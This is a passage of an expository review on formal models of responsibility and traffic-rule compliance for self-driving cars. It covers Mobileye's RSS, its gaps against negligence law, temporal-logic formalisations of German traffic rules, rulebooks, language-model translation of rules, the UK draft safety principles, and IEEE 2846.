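Hidden pedestrians are harder. Mobileye calculates that a forward-facing camera may not see a child behind a parked car until the child is less than 0.3 m ahead, and that even a car moving at 1 m/s needs more than 0.4 m to stop. To guarantee safety, a car would have to pass parked cars at less than walking pace.

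Mobileye's scenario study instead treats a car as blameless if it was travelling at a reasonable speed and meets two further conditions. First, the car must not accelerate after the child appears, and must brake until it stops or hits the child. Second, its average speed between the exposure time and the collision must be lower than the child's.

This test is stricter than it sounds. A car that brakes steadily averages at least half its original speed until it stops. So if the child runs at 10 km/h, a car that was doing more than 20 km/h and is still moving at the collision will always fail. Many people would excuse a driver who was doing 30 km/h and braked at once, so here the model does err against the car, as Mobileye promised. A slower car may pass, and under RSS the child is then to blame. Common-law courts usually compare a child's behaviour with that of other children of the same age,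 but the RSS rule takes no account of age.

### The duty to avoid a crash

A driver who only had to follow the basic proper response could watch another car drift into their lane, hold their course and be free of blame. Most people would blame a driver who had room to move over and didn't.

RSS adds a duty of evasion once a situation is dangerous and the other road user has failed to respond properly. The car predicts the other's path by assuming that it will keep its present acceleration or, if it is slowing down, keep slowing until it stops. The car then looks for a manoeuvre that would avoid a collision if the other followed that path, and that would leave both out of danger. The manoeuvre must begin in a way that respects the car's duties to everyone else and must stay within fixed limits on braking and acceleration. If such a manoeuvre exists and the car does not perform one, the car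 shares responsibility for the crash.

The manoeuvre may break traffic law. Shashua gives the example of crossing a solid line to escape a collision. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) describes a car changing lanes to avoid boxes falling off a truck.

But the car is not allowed to choose a minor crash to prevent a serious one. Shashua argues that judgements of severity are subjective and can miss something vital, such as a baby in the back seat of the car that seems safer to hit. The ban is easy to state and check, but it sometimes conflicts with common sense. Most people would want a car to scrape an empty parked car if that was the only way to avoid running over a child.

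*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) suggests a narrower rule. Once harm to somebody seems likely, the car may try to reduce it, but may not harm anyone who was not already in danger. This would permit hitting the parked car but forbid swerving into another pedestrian. Shashua says society could add an exception to RSS if it wanted one.

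### Is breaking the proper response negligent?

Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, define negligence as behaviour that falls below the care an ordinarily prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances, and they want courts to apply this test to software. *Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal category of "computer driver", so that people can bring negligence claims against the manufacturer. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, also by Koopman and Widen, explains that the standard of comparison would be an attentive and unimpaired human driver.

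Under RSS, as under negligence law, each crash is judged individually, so a company can't excuse a car that ran a red light by showing that its fleet is safer than human drivers on average.

However, a driver can break an RSS duty without being negligent. Weast observes that people often follow too closely to be sure of stopping if the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a gap of 45 m at 30 m/s as too defensive because ordinary highway drivers keep much less, yet with the earlier example values RSS requires 70 m. A driver who stays 60 m behind and never drops back has broken the proper response, but few courts would call that careless. The verdict depends heavily on the assumed limits. If both cars are assumed to brake at 8 m/s², 11.4 m is enough, and the same driver has done nothing wrong.

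Liability also requires that the breach helped to cause the harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats breach of a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for liability, and lists causal responsibility as a separate requirement. The RSS definition doesn't require causal responsibility. Suppose one car drifts very slowly towards its neighbour and doesn't correct its course, and the neighbour then swerves across and hits it. Both drivers broke their duty to stop moving sideways, so both are responsible under RSS, even if the slow drift made no difference.

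Courts in many places also divide fault into percentages. Under RSS, more than one party can be responsible, but the model can't measure how much each contributed, although some researchers try to learn such shares from data. Other formal definitions also differ from the law on this point. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility by degrees and concede that American legal practice sometimes does not consider degrees in their sense.

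### Can a car obey RSS and still be negligent?

Sudden braking is probably the clearest counterexample to Shashua's claim. In a single lane, RSS requires only that the car in front not brake harder than the assumed maximum. Suppose it brakes at 7.9 m/s² on a clear highway for no reason, and the car behind, which was slightly too close, hits it. Under RSS, only the rear driver is responsible. Most people would also blame the front driver, perhaps more than the rear driver.

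Self-driving cars sometimes brake for no reason that a following driver can see. Koopman and Widen imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, with the other driver blamed every time. The fleet would never be at fault but would still make the roads more dangerous. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to show that their cars cause fewer crashes than human drivers do and are in fewer crashes overall, whoever is at fault. RSS does not itself rule out an increase in rear-end crashes. The comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found no such increase for Waymo's cars, but it included only 13 crashes in which another driver hit one from behind.

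A car can also satisfy RSS while breaking traffic law, for example by rolling through a stop sign far enough ahead of the next car to keep a safe gap throughout. In the United States, a driver who breaks a traffic law without an excuse is usually automatically negligent (negligence per se). Koopman and Widen point out that Tesla had to recall cars that did not come to a full stop at stop signs.

Mobileye's defenders can fairly answer that nobody meant RSS to replace the traffic code. Weast separates explicit rules, such as speed limits, from implicit ones, such as keeping a safe distance, and presents RSS as a model of the implicit rules. A self-driving car would have to obey both kinds, so compliance with RSS alone cannot show that the car was not at fault.

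Prudent drivers also act before anyone has broken a rule. Many would slow down at once if they saw a child chasing a ball along the pavement of a main road. RSS lets a car with priority assume that the child will stay on the pavement, and requires the car to take evasive action only once the situation is already dangerous. Koopman and Widen argue that computer drivers should expect foreseeable violations, including speeding, rolling stops and people crossing away from marked crossings.

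One example is based on a real robotaxi crash. A self-driving car turns left in front of a speeding car in a turn-only lane, expecting the other car to slow down and turn. When that doesn't happen, it makes an emergency stop in the other car's path. The company says the other driver was more at fault, so the injuries should not count against its safety record.

RSS might have prevented this crash. It uses the other car's actual speed if that car is in view, and when the other car's route is uncertain, it requires a response that is safe for every possible route. The self-driving car would have had to wait, unless its engineers had treated the lane marking as proof that the other car would turn. RSS deals less well with what happens after a car stops. Its usual response is to brake, but Koopman and Widen note that a stationary car can block emergency vehicles or be hit by a train.

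### The argument over who defines blame

Mobileye's early publicity invited suspicion about its motives. Intel, then its parent company, said the formula would ensure a car did not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". The Register's *Mobileye's autonomous cars are heading to California* (2018) objected that safety would depend on the car owner's definition of "cause", and called the approach "dangerously myopic".

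Shashua had already rejected the charge that RSS was a shield against liability. He argued that human judgement includes avoiding accidents as well as blame, and that a car that used its right of way to hit somebody would be at fault under RSS. This is a good answer when another driver has run a red light, but it doesn't help with needless braking, where, under the model, the front car has nothing to avoid.

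Shashua also believes the industry needs a formal notion of blame, because suppliers and car makers, not passengers, would be liable after a crash (Xconomy, *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech*, 2018). Hasuo agrees that unclear liability is a serious burden on manufacturers and sees RSS as an answer.

Some legal scholars doubt that courts need this help, or need it yet. Casey (2020), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, points out that faulty software has killed people before, and that establishing fault did not require finding the faulty line of code. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies driverless cars, welcomed Mobileye's proposal but thought it too soon for regulators to "calcify" what were still technical conversations, according to Stanford CIS's *How do you define “safe driving” in terms a machine can understand?*

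The law might also move away from fault. Legal Theory Blog's *Ito on Permitted Risk in the Age of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises a proposal by Keiichi Ito to make the public authorities that approve self-driving cars liable for accidents, with manufacturers paying into a fund. Under this scheme, an RSS verdict would matter much less for compensation.

Mobileye no longer relies only on blame. Its later safety methodology calls for an average time between failures at least as good as the human record and, separately, for the elimination of unreasonable risk. Mobileye also wants each company to say openly where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. The failure-rate target partly meets Koopman and Widen's demand, because it can reveal problems that looking only at fault would miss.

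### The pre-crash scenarios

Mobileye's main evidence for soundness is its study of American crashes. In 2007 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, published a list of 37 typical situations that lead to crashes. Together they describe 99.4% of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye applied RSS to those that involve more than one road user, with these results:

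| Situation | Responsible under RSS |
|---|---|
| Car ahead speeds up, drives slowly, brakes or stops | The rear car |
| Car changes lane, turns or drifts into a neighbour going the same way | The car that moved across, if it left too little room |
| Car overtakes or drifts into oncoming traffic | The car that left its lane, or both cars if they still had room to stop |
| Car runs a red light or stop sign, fails to give way, or turns left across traffic | Usually the car without priority, but the other car if it had room to stop |
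| Car hits a hidden pedestrian or other vulnerable road user | The car, unless it passes the tests of speed and braking |

The study shows that RSS can give an answer in a wide range of common situations, but it is much weaker evidence that those answers agree with human judgement. Mobileye worked out the RSS answers and also decided what people would think of them. It did not ask a panel of drivers or compare its answers with police reports or court decisions.

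The 99.4% figure is the share of crashes that NHTSA's list of 37 scenarios covers. Mobileye does not give a figure for the share that RSS covers. Shashua wrote in 2017 that all 37 scenarios fit the model, but the published study works through only about 14 and leaves out vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects.

Some of the verdicts in the table are open to dispute. When a car ahead brakes, the study assigns blame to the rear car regardless of why the front one braked. If a car overtakes into oncoming traffic and neither driver stops, though both have room to, they are equally responsible under RSS. Many people would put more blame on the driver on the wrong side of the road.

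Mobileye says the harder cases are in the "grey area", where people have no clear measure of what violates the right of way. RSS is useful there because it gives a definite answer. But if people have no settled view, the model has no human judgement to agree with, and its answer is a choice about what the norm should be.

### The missing comparison with human verdicts

Very few studies, if any, compare RSS verdicts with those of courts or ordinary people. Later papers can take the link to the law for granted. For example, *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* still introduces RSS as a mathematical treatment of safety based on the duty of care. Hasuo more carefully separates the proof that the rules prevent collisions from the argument that a car obeying them acts responsibly. He notes that the second is not a rigorous theorem,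 because the five common-sense rules are not formally defined.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which asked mock jurors about harm involving generative AI, shows how a comparison with human judgement might work. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party, such as whether it caused the harm, whether it had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it was able to. Their answers reliably predicted which party they would consider more at fault. RSS already has counterparts for two of these factors, since the proper response is an obligation and the search for an evasive manoeuvre tests ability. Researchers could show people reconstructed crashes, ask similar questions and see where people's verdicts differ from the model's.

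Anyone comparing a model with human judgement has to choose whose judgement to use. Weast notes that careful driving can mean different things in China and the United States, so a set of numbers that is sound in one country may not be sound in another. Human verdicts, unlike RSS verdicts, can also depend on how badly someone was hurt. *The Knowledge of Causes and the Secret Motions of Things* discusses a Dutch driver who claimed to have relied on another person's gesture before a crash that killed a boy. The courts considered the gesture irrelevant, and the chapter argues that they seem to have applied a stricter standard of care because the boy died.

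Researchers would also need precise recordings of each crash, because an RSS verdict depends on when the danger began. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), which translates the model into formal logic, points out that delays could give the two cars different starting times for the same accident. The two recordings could then lead to different conclusions about who failed to respond in time.

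## Writing traffic law in formal logic

RSS turns a general duty of care into mathematics and leaves the traffic code to other software. Other researchers translate the traffic code itself, rule by rule, into formulas that a computer can check against a drive, using court decisions and legal commentaries to interpret the statute. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, object that RSS has no legal basis because its rules do not come from national law.

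Most of this work uses the German traffic code (StVO) or the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty on which many countries base their own codes. Both texts are vague because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, as Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. A self-driving car records the traffic around it, so it can follow and check a much more precise rule.

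### Statements about time

Traffic rules often concern order and duration. For example, a driver may have to stop, wait and then go. Ordinary logic combines statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but it has no direct way to express when they are true. *Temporal logic* adds operators for this. Its simplest common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), treats a drive as a sequence of moments. At each moment, a basic statement such as "the car is stationary" is either true or false.

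| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G *p* ("always") | *p* is true now and at every later moment | G (the car is within the speed limit) |
| F *p* ("eventually") | *p* is true now or at some later moment | F (the car is back in the right-hand lane) |
| *p* U *q* ("until") | *q* is true now or later, and *p* is true at every moment before that | (the car is stationary) U (the light is green) |

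The operators can be nested. For example, G (the car is at a red light → ((the car is stationary) U (the light is green))) means that whenever the car is at a red light, it remains stationary until the light is green.

LTL cannot express how long something lasts. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, so G with the interval [0, 3] means "for the next three seconds". Signal temporal logic works directly on measured quantities such as speed, and can give the margin by which a drive satisfies or violates a rule.

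### From statute to formula

Paragraph 5(4) of the StVO requires drivers who have overtaken to return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible" without obstructing the road user they passed. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz et al., 2017) translates this rule in three steps.

They began with the legal literature, which gives no fixed distance for moving back in after overtaking. The returning driver must not force anyone to brake, and must leave enough room for the overtaken vehicle to stop behind the returning car if that car makes an emergency stop.

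Next they wrote the rule in LTL, treating each legal concept as a basic statement whose exact meaning could wait:

- G (merging ↔ safe to return)
- G (finishing the overtaking → safe distance to the rear)

The first formula expresses "as soon as possible". Its double arrow means that the car starts to merge exactly when it is safe to return. The second formula expresses the ban on obstructing the other vehicle.

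Finally, they defined the basic statements in terms of positions and speeds. For instance, overtaking starts when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when it is completely back in its original lane. The safe distance comes from a calculation like the one in RSS. Suppose a car at 30 m/s has just passed a lorry at 22 m/s. If the lorry driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s², the lorry needs 82.5 m to stop. The car, braking at 8 m/s², needs 56.25 m. The car must therefore be at least 26.25 m ahead before it moves in. It gains 8 m every second, so it reaches that point about 3.3 seconds after its rear bumper clears the front of the lorry.

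Rizaldi and colleagues used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that their software for detecting lanes and overtaking meets its definitions. The proof can't show that the formulas express the law correctly, and the first formula is questionable. In their definitions, "merging" is true only at the moment the car starts to move back. The gap is still large enough a moment later, so "safe to return" must mean the *first* moment at which the gap is large enough, or every driver would break the rule. Even then, a driver who stays out to pass a second lorry just ahead breaks the rule, although many people would consider staying out sensible.

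*Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) treats the equivalent Chinese rule similarly. The rule requires a "necessary safe distance" before the driver returns to the lane, and the engineers choose the threshold in a separate step.

In an earlier paper, *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff (2015) formalised some of the Vienna Convention's rules for highways. They hoped that a car that provably obeyed the law could not be held responsible for a collision. One of the rules is that drivers should not cause damage to other road users, which their formula translates as a requirement that the car's outline never overlap anyone else's. Because the formula omits the word "cause", a car waiting at a red light breaks the rule if somebody drives into it.

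### Testing the formulas on human drivers

Maierhofer and colleagues wrote rules for German interstates in MTL, based on the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. Before writing each formula they stated the rule precisely in ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it. They then tested eight of the rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German highways, with these results:

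| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.9% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| Do not stop; do not turn round or reverse; leave an emergency lane | 100% each |
| All eight rules | 36.6% |

The safe-distance rule is fairly lenient. It assumes a response time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal braking, so two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of only about 11 m, compared with 70 m for RSS with the earlier example values. Drivers also have three seconds to restore the gap after another vehicle cuts in. More than a third of the vehicles still broke the rule, even though each recording lasted only a few seconds.

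One explanation is that people often break the law, and another is that the formulas are stricter than the law as police and courts apply it. The test can't distinguish between them, because nobody asked a judge or a police officer to assess the same drives. The perfect scores are even less informative, because no vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or had to form an emergency lane. They show only that those three formulas raised no false alarms.

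The later work on junctions has a similar problem. It covers stop signs, traffic lights, priority and left turns, but leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, hand signals from police officers and blocked views. At two German junctions, about 90% of the recorded vehicles counted as obeying the stop-sign rule, but most never passed a stop sign. Roughly a fifth or more of those that did must therefore have broken the rule. Many rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it. No recorded junction had traffic lights, so Maierhofer and colleagues tested the traffic-light rule on simulated traffic and hand-made scenarios.

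In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote LTL rules for dual carriageways, after finding that nobody had yet produced a consistent set of such rules for any one type of road. They also tested their formulas on a public dataset.

Tests on ordinary traffic can miss serious mistakes in a formula. The printed definition of unnecessary braking says "if the car is braking, then ..." where it should say "the car is braking, and ...". An "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so under this definition every car that is not braking counts as braking unnecessarily. The software presumably used the intended version, since 95% of vehicles passed.

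The rule for yellow lights has a subtler flaw. It forbids a driver to cross on yellow if stopping without hard braking has been possible ever since the light changed. Suppose a driver at 14 m/s is 40 m from the junction when the light turns yellow. Braking at 4 m/s² would stop the car in 24.5 m, so the driver should stop. But if the driver carries on until the car is less than 24.5 m from the junction, stopping without hard braking is no longer possible, so the condition becomes false and the driver can cross on yellow without breaking the rule. The condition should be whether the driver could have stopped without hard braking when the light changed.

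### Putting numbers on vague words

The StVO forbids drivers to brake hard without good reason. No court needs a number for "hard" or a list of good reasons, but a computer does. These are some of the thresholds that Maierhofer and colleagues used in their two sets of rules:

| Concept | Formal version |
|---|---|
| Braking unnecessarily | Braking harder than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead, or over 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead when the gap is safe |
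| Impeding the traffic flow | Driving at least 54 km/h below the speed that limits and visibility allow, with no slow vehicle ahead |
| Driving only slightly faster than a queue on the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Stopping at a stop sign | Staying within 1 m of the line at no more than 0.1 m/s for three seconds |
| Endangering another car at a junction | Making it brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m, or using the same space less than 1 s before it or 0.5 s after it |

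These values are "user-defined", and some are easy to dispute. For example, a driver who stops completely for two seconds at a stop sign breaks the rule, though few people would object.

Unlike RSS, the braking rule prohibits braking hard on a clear highway for no reason. But the formula refers only to other vehicles, so braking hard for a deer also violates it. Engineers could add exceptions for deer and fallen branches, but "good reason" also covers cases that nobody has thought of yet.

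### Exceptions and conflicts

If a parked van blocks the lane beside a solid line, most people accept that a driver may cross the line to pass it when the road is clear. The formula G (not crossing a solid line) allows no exceptions, so a car following it would wait behind the van until the van moved.

Engineers can write an exception into the formula, and sometimes the law already contains one. The Vienna Convention requires drivers to keep to the rightmost free lane "except for overtaking". Rizaldi and Althoff point out that without this phrase, a driver who had just passed another car would have to move back at once but also leave a sufficient distance first. The Convention also exempts priority vehicles from most of its rules, and they treat this exemption as a "metarule" that changes the meaning of the other rules.

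A long list of exceptions makes a formula hard to read and check. Some researchers therefore use *defeasible logic*, in which a general rule applies unless a stronger one overrides it. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes how Bhuiyan used a defeasible logic for the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and evaluated it in simulated scenarios.

Rules can also conflict without anyone noticing. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a small model of states and clocks, then running the models side by side to find rules that can't all be followed at once. Finding a conflict does not settle what the car should do, because in plain temporal logic every possible drive then violates the combined formula, and the formula does not rank a small breach above a disastrous one.

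### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) handles both exceptions and conflicts by ranking the rules. The researchers developed the method at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a score of zero or more, based on how badly the outcome breaks the rule. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit.

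A *rulebook* is a set of such rules with a ranking that may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi and colleagues call this ranking a "pre-order" because two rules may also share a rank. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly, *y* breaks some higher-ranked rule more badly.

Their main example works for the parked van. The car has four possible paths, and 1 means that a path breaks the rule:

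| Path | Do not get stuck | Stay in lane | Keep clear of obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B: squeeze past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C: cross the line to pass | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D: cross the line and swing out wide | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A fourth rule prefers shorter paths, and the paths get longer from A to D. Suppose "do not get stuck" ranks highest and path length lowest, with the other two rules in between and unranked against each other.

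C beats A, because A breaks the highest rule and C does not. C also beats D, because they differ only in length. B and C can't be compared, because B passes too close to the van, C leaves the lane, and neither rule outranks the other. The car may choose either B or C.

An engineer or regulator can rank the two middle rules to get a definite answer. If clearance matters more, the order from best to worst is C, D, B, A. If staying in lane matters more, it is B, C, D, A. Adding a ranking never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. When Censi and colleagues tried both versions in nuTonomy's planner, the car crossed the line when clearance ranked higher and squeezed past within its lane when staying in lane ranked higher.

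The exception for parked vans now follows from the ranking, so nobody has to write it down. A top-ranked rule against collisions stops the car from crossing into oncoming traffic. But someone still has to define "stuck". If the definition includes waiting in a queue at a traffic light, the car will pass the queue on the wrong side of the road.

A strict ranking can also give too much weight to tiny differences. Suppose the clearance threshold is 1 m and clearance outranks staying in lane. If the car can pass the van at 99 cm within its lane, it will cross the line to gain the last centimetre. Censi and colleagues allow rules of equal rank to be combined in a weighted sum. This avoids the problem, but someone has to choose the weights.

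They also claim that a rulebook "fully captures" RSS if it ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding those that others cause. In one test, they gave the planner false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner steered into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions that were the car's fault counted more, it kept the car in its lane, although the impact would be faster. This reproduces one consequence of RSS, but the rulebook can't be applied without first determining who would be at fault, and most of RSS, including its rules on priority, exists to determine that.

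NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimate that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, including a rule against scaring farm animals. They think public debate and regulation, not engineers alone, should settle the most important priorities.

### Letting language models draft the formulas

Experts have to write and check all these formulas, so researchers have tried using language models to draft them. *TR2MTL* (2024) translates traffic rules into MTL with a person involved. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the need for human involvement.

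They took 20 rules from German court decisions about the solid white line and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, translate them into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. They compared three methods:

| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Four stages: identify who may do what, describe the scene, write the logic, format the answer | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Direct translation, with 19 worked examples | 12 of 20 (60%) |
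| Translation from simplified, semi-formal English, with 19 worked examples | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Describing the scene should help because legal texts leave much unsaid. A rule against using the oncoming lane, for example, is written for readers who already know that a solid line can separate two directions of traffic. But with only 20 rules, the 95% confidence interval for the best method runs from about 53% to 89%, so its lead could be due to chance. GPT-4.1 is well behind the best models of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes.

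Translations with an error rate of one in four could still be a useful first draft, since human experts also publish faulty formulas. But that rate is far too high for a car to use the translations unchecked, and someone would have to review all 20 to find the five wrong ones. The model could also add new terms when none of the 60 it was given fit, and Zin and colleagues leave the handling of those terms to future work. A logically correct formula is still useless if it contains a term that the car's software can't evaluate.

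Mistakes in the formulas matter less when the formulas only generate tests, because they do not directly control a car. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft descriptions of dangerous situations for such tests. A bad draft may waste a test or leave a gap in the testing.

### Standards left in words

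Regulators can also choose not to translate their policy into formal logic. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to consider a Statement of Safety Principles when deciding whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a draft of the statement published for consultation in June 2026, sets a minimum standard of being as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", who are safer than the average driver.

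The draft's ten principles are all written in ordinary language. For example, vehicles should obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards "proactively", behave predictably, and interact safely with emergency services and vulnerable road users. Participants in public workshops often found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, but they could easily describe the behaviour they associated with it.

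The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Early British deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results, a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and collision figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. These are good reasons not to base authorisation on crash rates, but much weaker reasons to avoid precise rules of behaviour, which engineers can test beforehand in simulation or on a track.

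For now, officials are looking to the methods of driving examiners. British agencies have adapted the examiners' assessment framework for self-driving vehicles. In its work on automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for examiners. An experienced examiner can recognise a good reason for braking without consulting a list. But an examiner sees only a sample of drives, and nobody can prove that a car will always satisfy a standard that depends partly on the examiner's judgement.

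The draft also does not rank its principles, which leaves conflicts between them unresolved. If an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, the principle on emergency services may favour edging forward to let it through, while the principle on traffic law favours staying put. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to all ten principles, which leaves room for judgement but gives the engineers who program the car little guidance.

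The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The law firm CMS expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). ITS UK, an association of transport technology companies, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence (*Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026).

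## What the machine may assume about others

Every formal guarantee depends on other people keeping within certain limits. The RSS proof for a following car, for example, holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than the model assumes. The German traffic rules formalized in temporal logic need the same kind of limit wherever they mention a safe distance. If the limit is wrong, the proof may still be valid, but its guarantee does not apply to real traffic.

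### Possible, foreseeable and likely

IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. In an overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as *reasonably foreseeable* if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

Foreseeable behaviour need not be likely. On most trips nobody in front makes an emergency stop, but a driver should still leave room for one. Other behaviour is possible without being foreseeable in any useful sense. A boulder could fall onto the road and stop the car ahead faster than any brakes could, but hardly anyone leaves a gap long enough for that.

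The working group behind the standard reviewed 30 documents on how road users move. The top speeds it found for people on foot included 1.8 m/s for walking, 4.0 m/s for jogging and 12.4 m/s for running, which is about Usain Bolt's peak speed. Someone 3 m from a car's path would reach it in 1.7 seconds at the walking speed and a quarter of a second at the running speed. A car doing 30 km/h would travel 14 m in the first case and 2 m in the second. If the car had to assume that anyone might run into its path at 12.4 m/s, it could hardly pass anyone on a pavement.

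The definition does not specify how rare an event must be before a driver may ignore it. "Measurable" is a weak test, because a fleet as large as Waymo's can record behaviour that few drivers would meet in a lifetime. Taken literally, the definition counts more behaviour as foreseeable as fleets grow.

### How one limit enters the guarantee

The RSS formula for following distance subtracts the leader's stopping distance, which depends on the hardest braking that the model allows the leader. For two cars at 30 m/s, with the earlier example values for everything else, the effect is large:

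| Leader's assumed hardest braking | Leader's stopping distance | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 90.0 m | 36.1 m |
| 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | 69.9 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.0 m | 81.1 m |
| No limit (the leader stops dead) | 0 m | 126.1 m |

If the follower assumes the leader will brake at no more than 8 m/s² and keeps a gap of 69.9 m, but the leader brakes at 10 m/s², the follower may need 11.25 m more to stop than it has. In the worst case, it hits the stationary leader at 34 km/h. That case requires the follower to speed up while it reacts and then brake at only 4 m/s². If it brakes at 8 m/s² instead, it stops with 47 m to spare. Safety is no longer guaranteed when the assumption is broken, but a crash usually happens only if other things go wrong too.

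### A standard without numbers

IEEE (2022) published the standard on 22 April 2022. It lists common driving situations and, for each, the limits on other road users that a safety model must consider. The overview, which dates from shortly before publication, includes these:

| Situation | Limits to assume for the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving beside someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
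| Driving between two others | For the one behind: highest acceleration, gentlest braking, longest response time |
| Pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
| Someone coming the other way | Highest acceleration, gentlest braking |
| Junction with a clear view | Hardest and gentlest braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
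| Junction with a blocked view | Hardest braking, fastest change of direction, highest acceleration forwards and sideways |

The list is not exhaustive. Engineers can combine the situations to describe more complicated ones.

The standard represents each limit with a symbol but does not set its value. A model must assume a maximum braking rate for the car ahead, for example, but the developer or a regulator decides whether that is 6 or 10 m/s². The working group wanted a standard that would suit any technology, speed and place, and it lists support for regional differences in behaviour as one feature of a good model. The research it reviewed also had gaps for some regions and some kinds of road user, which would have made it a poor basis for universal values.

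IEEE 2846 gives no numbers, so it cannot separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, although the overview calls it the only standard to provide "a framework for acceptable risk". A company could assume that no vehicle ahead ever brakes harder than 3 m/s² and still have "considered" the limit, although it would struggle to argue that harder braking was unforeseeable. The standard suggests ways to check that a model uses its assumptions, from formal proof to tests on public roads, but sets no pass mark. According to IEEE, it also excludes errors in sensing and prediction.

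The working group has since filled some of the gaps with an amendment, IEEE 2846a, which covers lane changes, merging lanes and more kinds of road user. It also gives guidance on building complex situations from simple ones. In January 2023, IEEE expected to finish the amendment in early 2024 (IEEE 2023), but the approved draft did not go on sale until May 2026, with the formal version due that summer.

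A companion document, IEEE 3321, explains how to choose the missing values. IEEE (2025) published it on 28 April 2025 as a recommended practice, which offers guidance rather than requirements. Developers first identify the situations and road users that matter. They then decide which assumptions apply and update them as the situation unfolds. For instance, a car might expect a cyclist to ride straight on until the cyclist signals a turn. Finally, they choose values and check how the safety model behaves with them against a performance target. The values depend heavily on that target, because a developer who tolerates more risk can justify milder assumptions.

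In May 2026 the group's eight voting members were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox (IEEE, 2026). Four more companies took part without a vote, and regulators occasionally attended as observers. Francesca Favaro of Waymo was interim chair. Mobileye had no vote, and neither did any organisation of pedestrians, cyclists or insurers. All eight voting members make, supply or use self-driving technology, so they have an interest in how much a car may assume about the people around it.

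### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the chip maker Nvidia's own safety model. Each road user has a *safety procedure*. For a car, this usually means steadying the steering and braking to a stop at least as hard as a set schedule requires. A second schedule gives the hardest possible braking. Together, the two schedules define all the places the car could be at each future moment, and this region of space and time is the car's *claimed set*.

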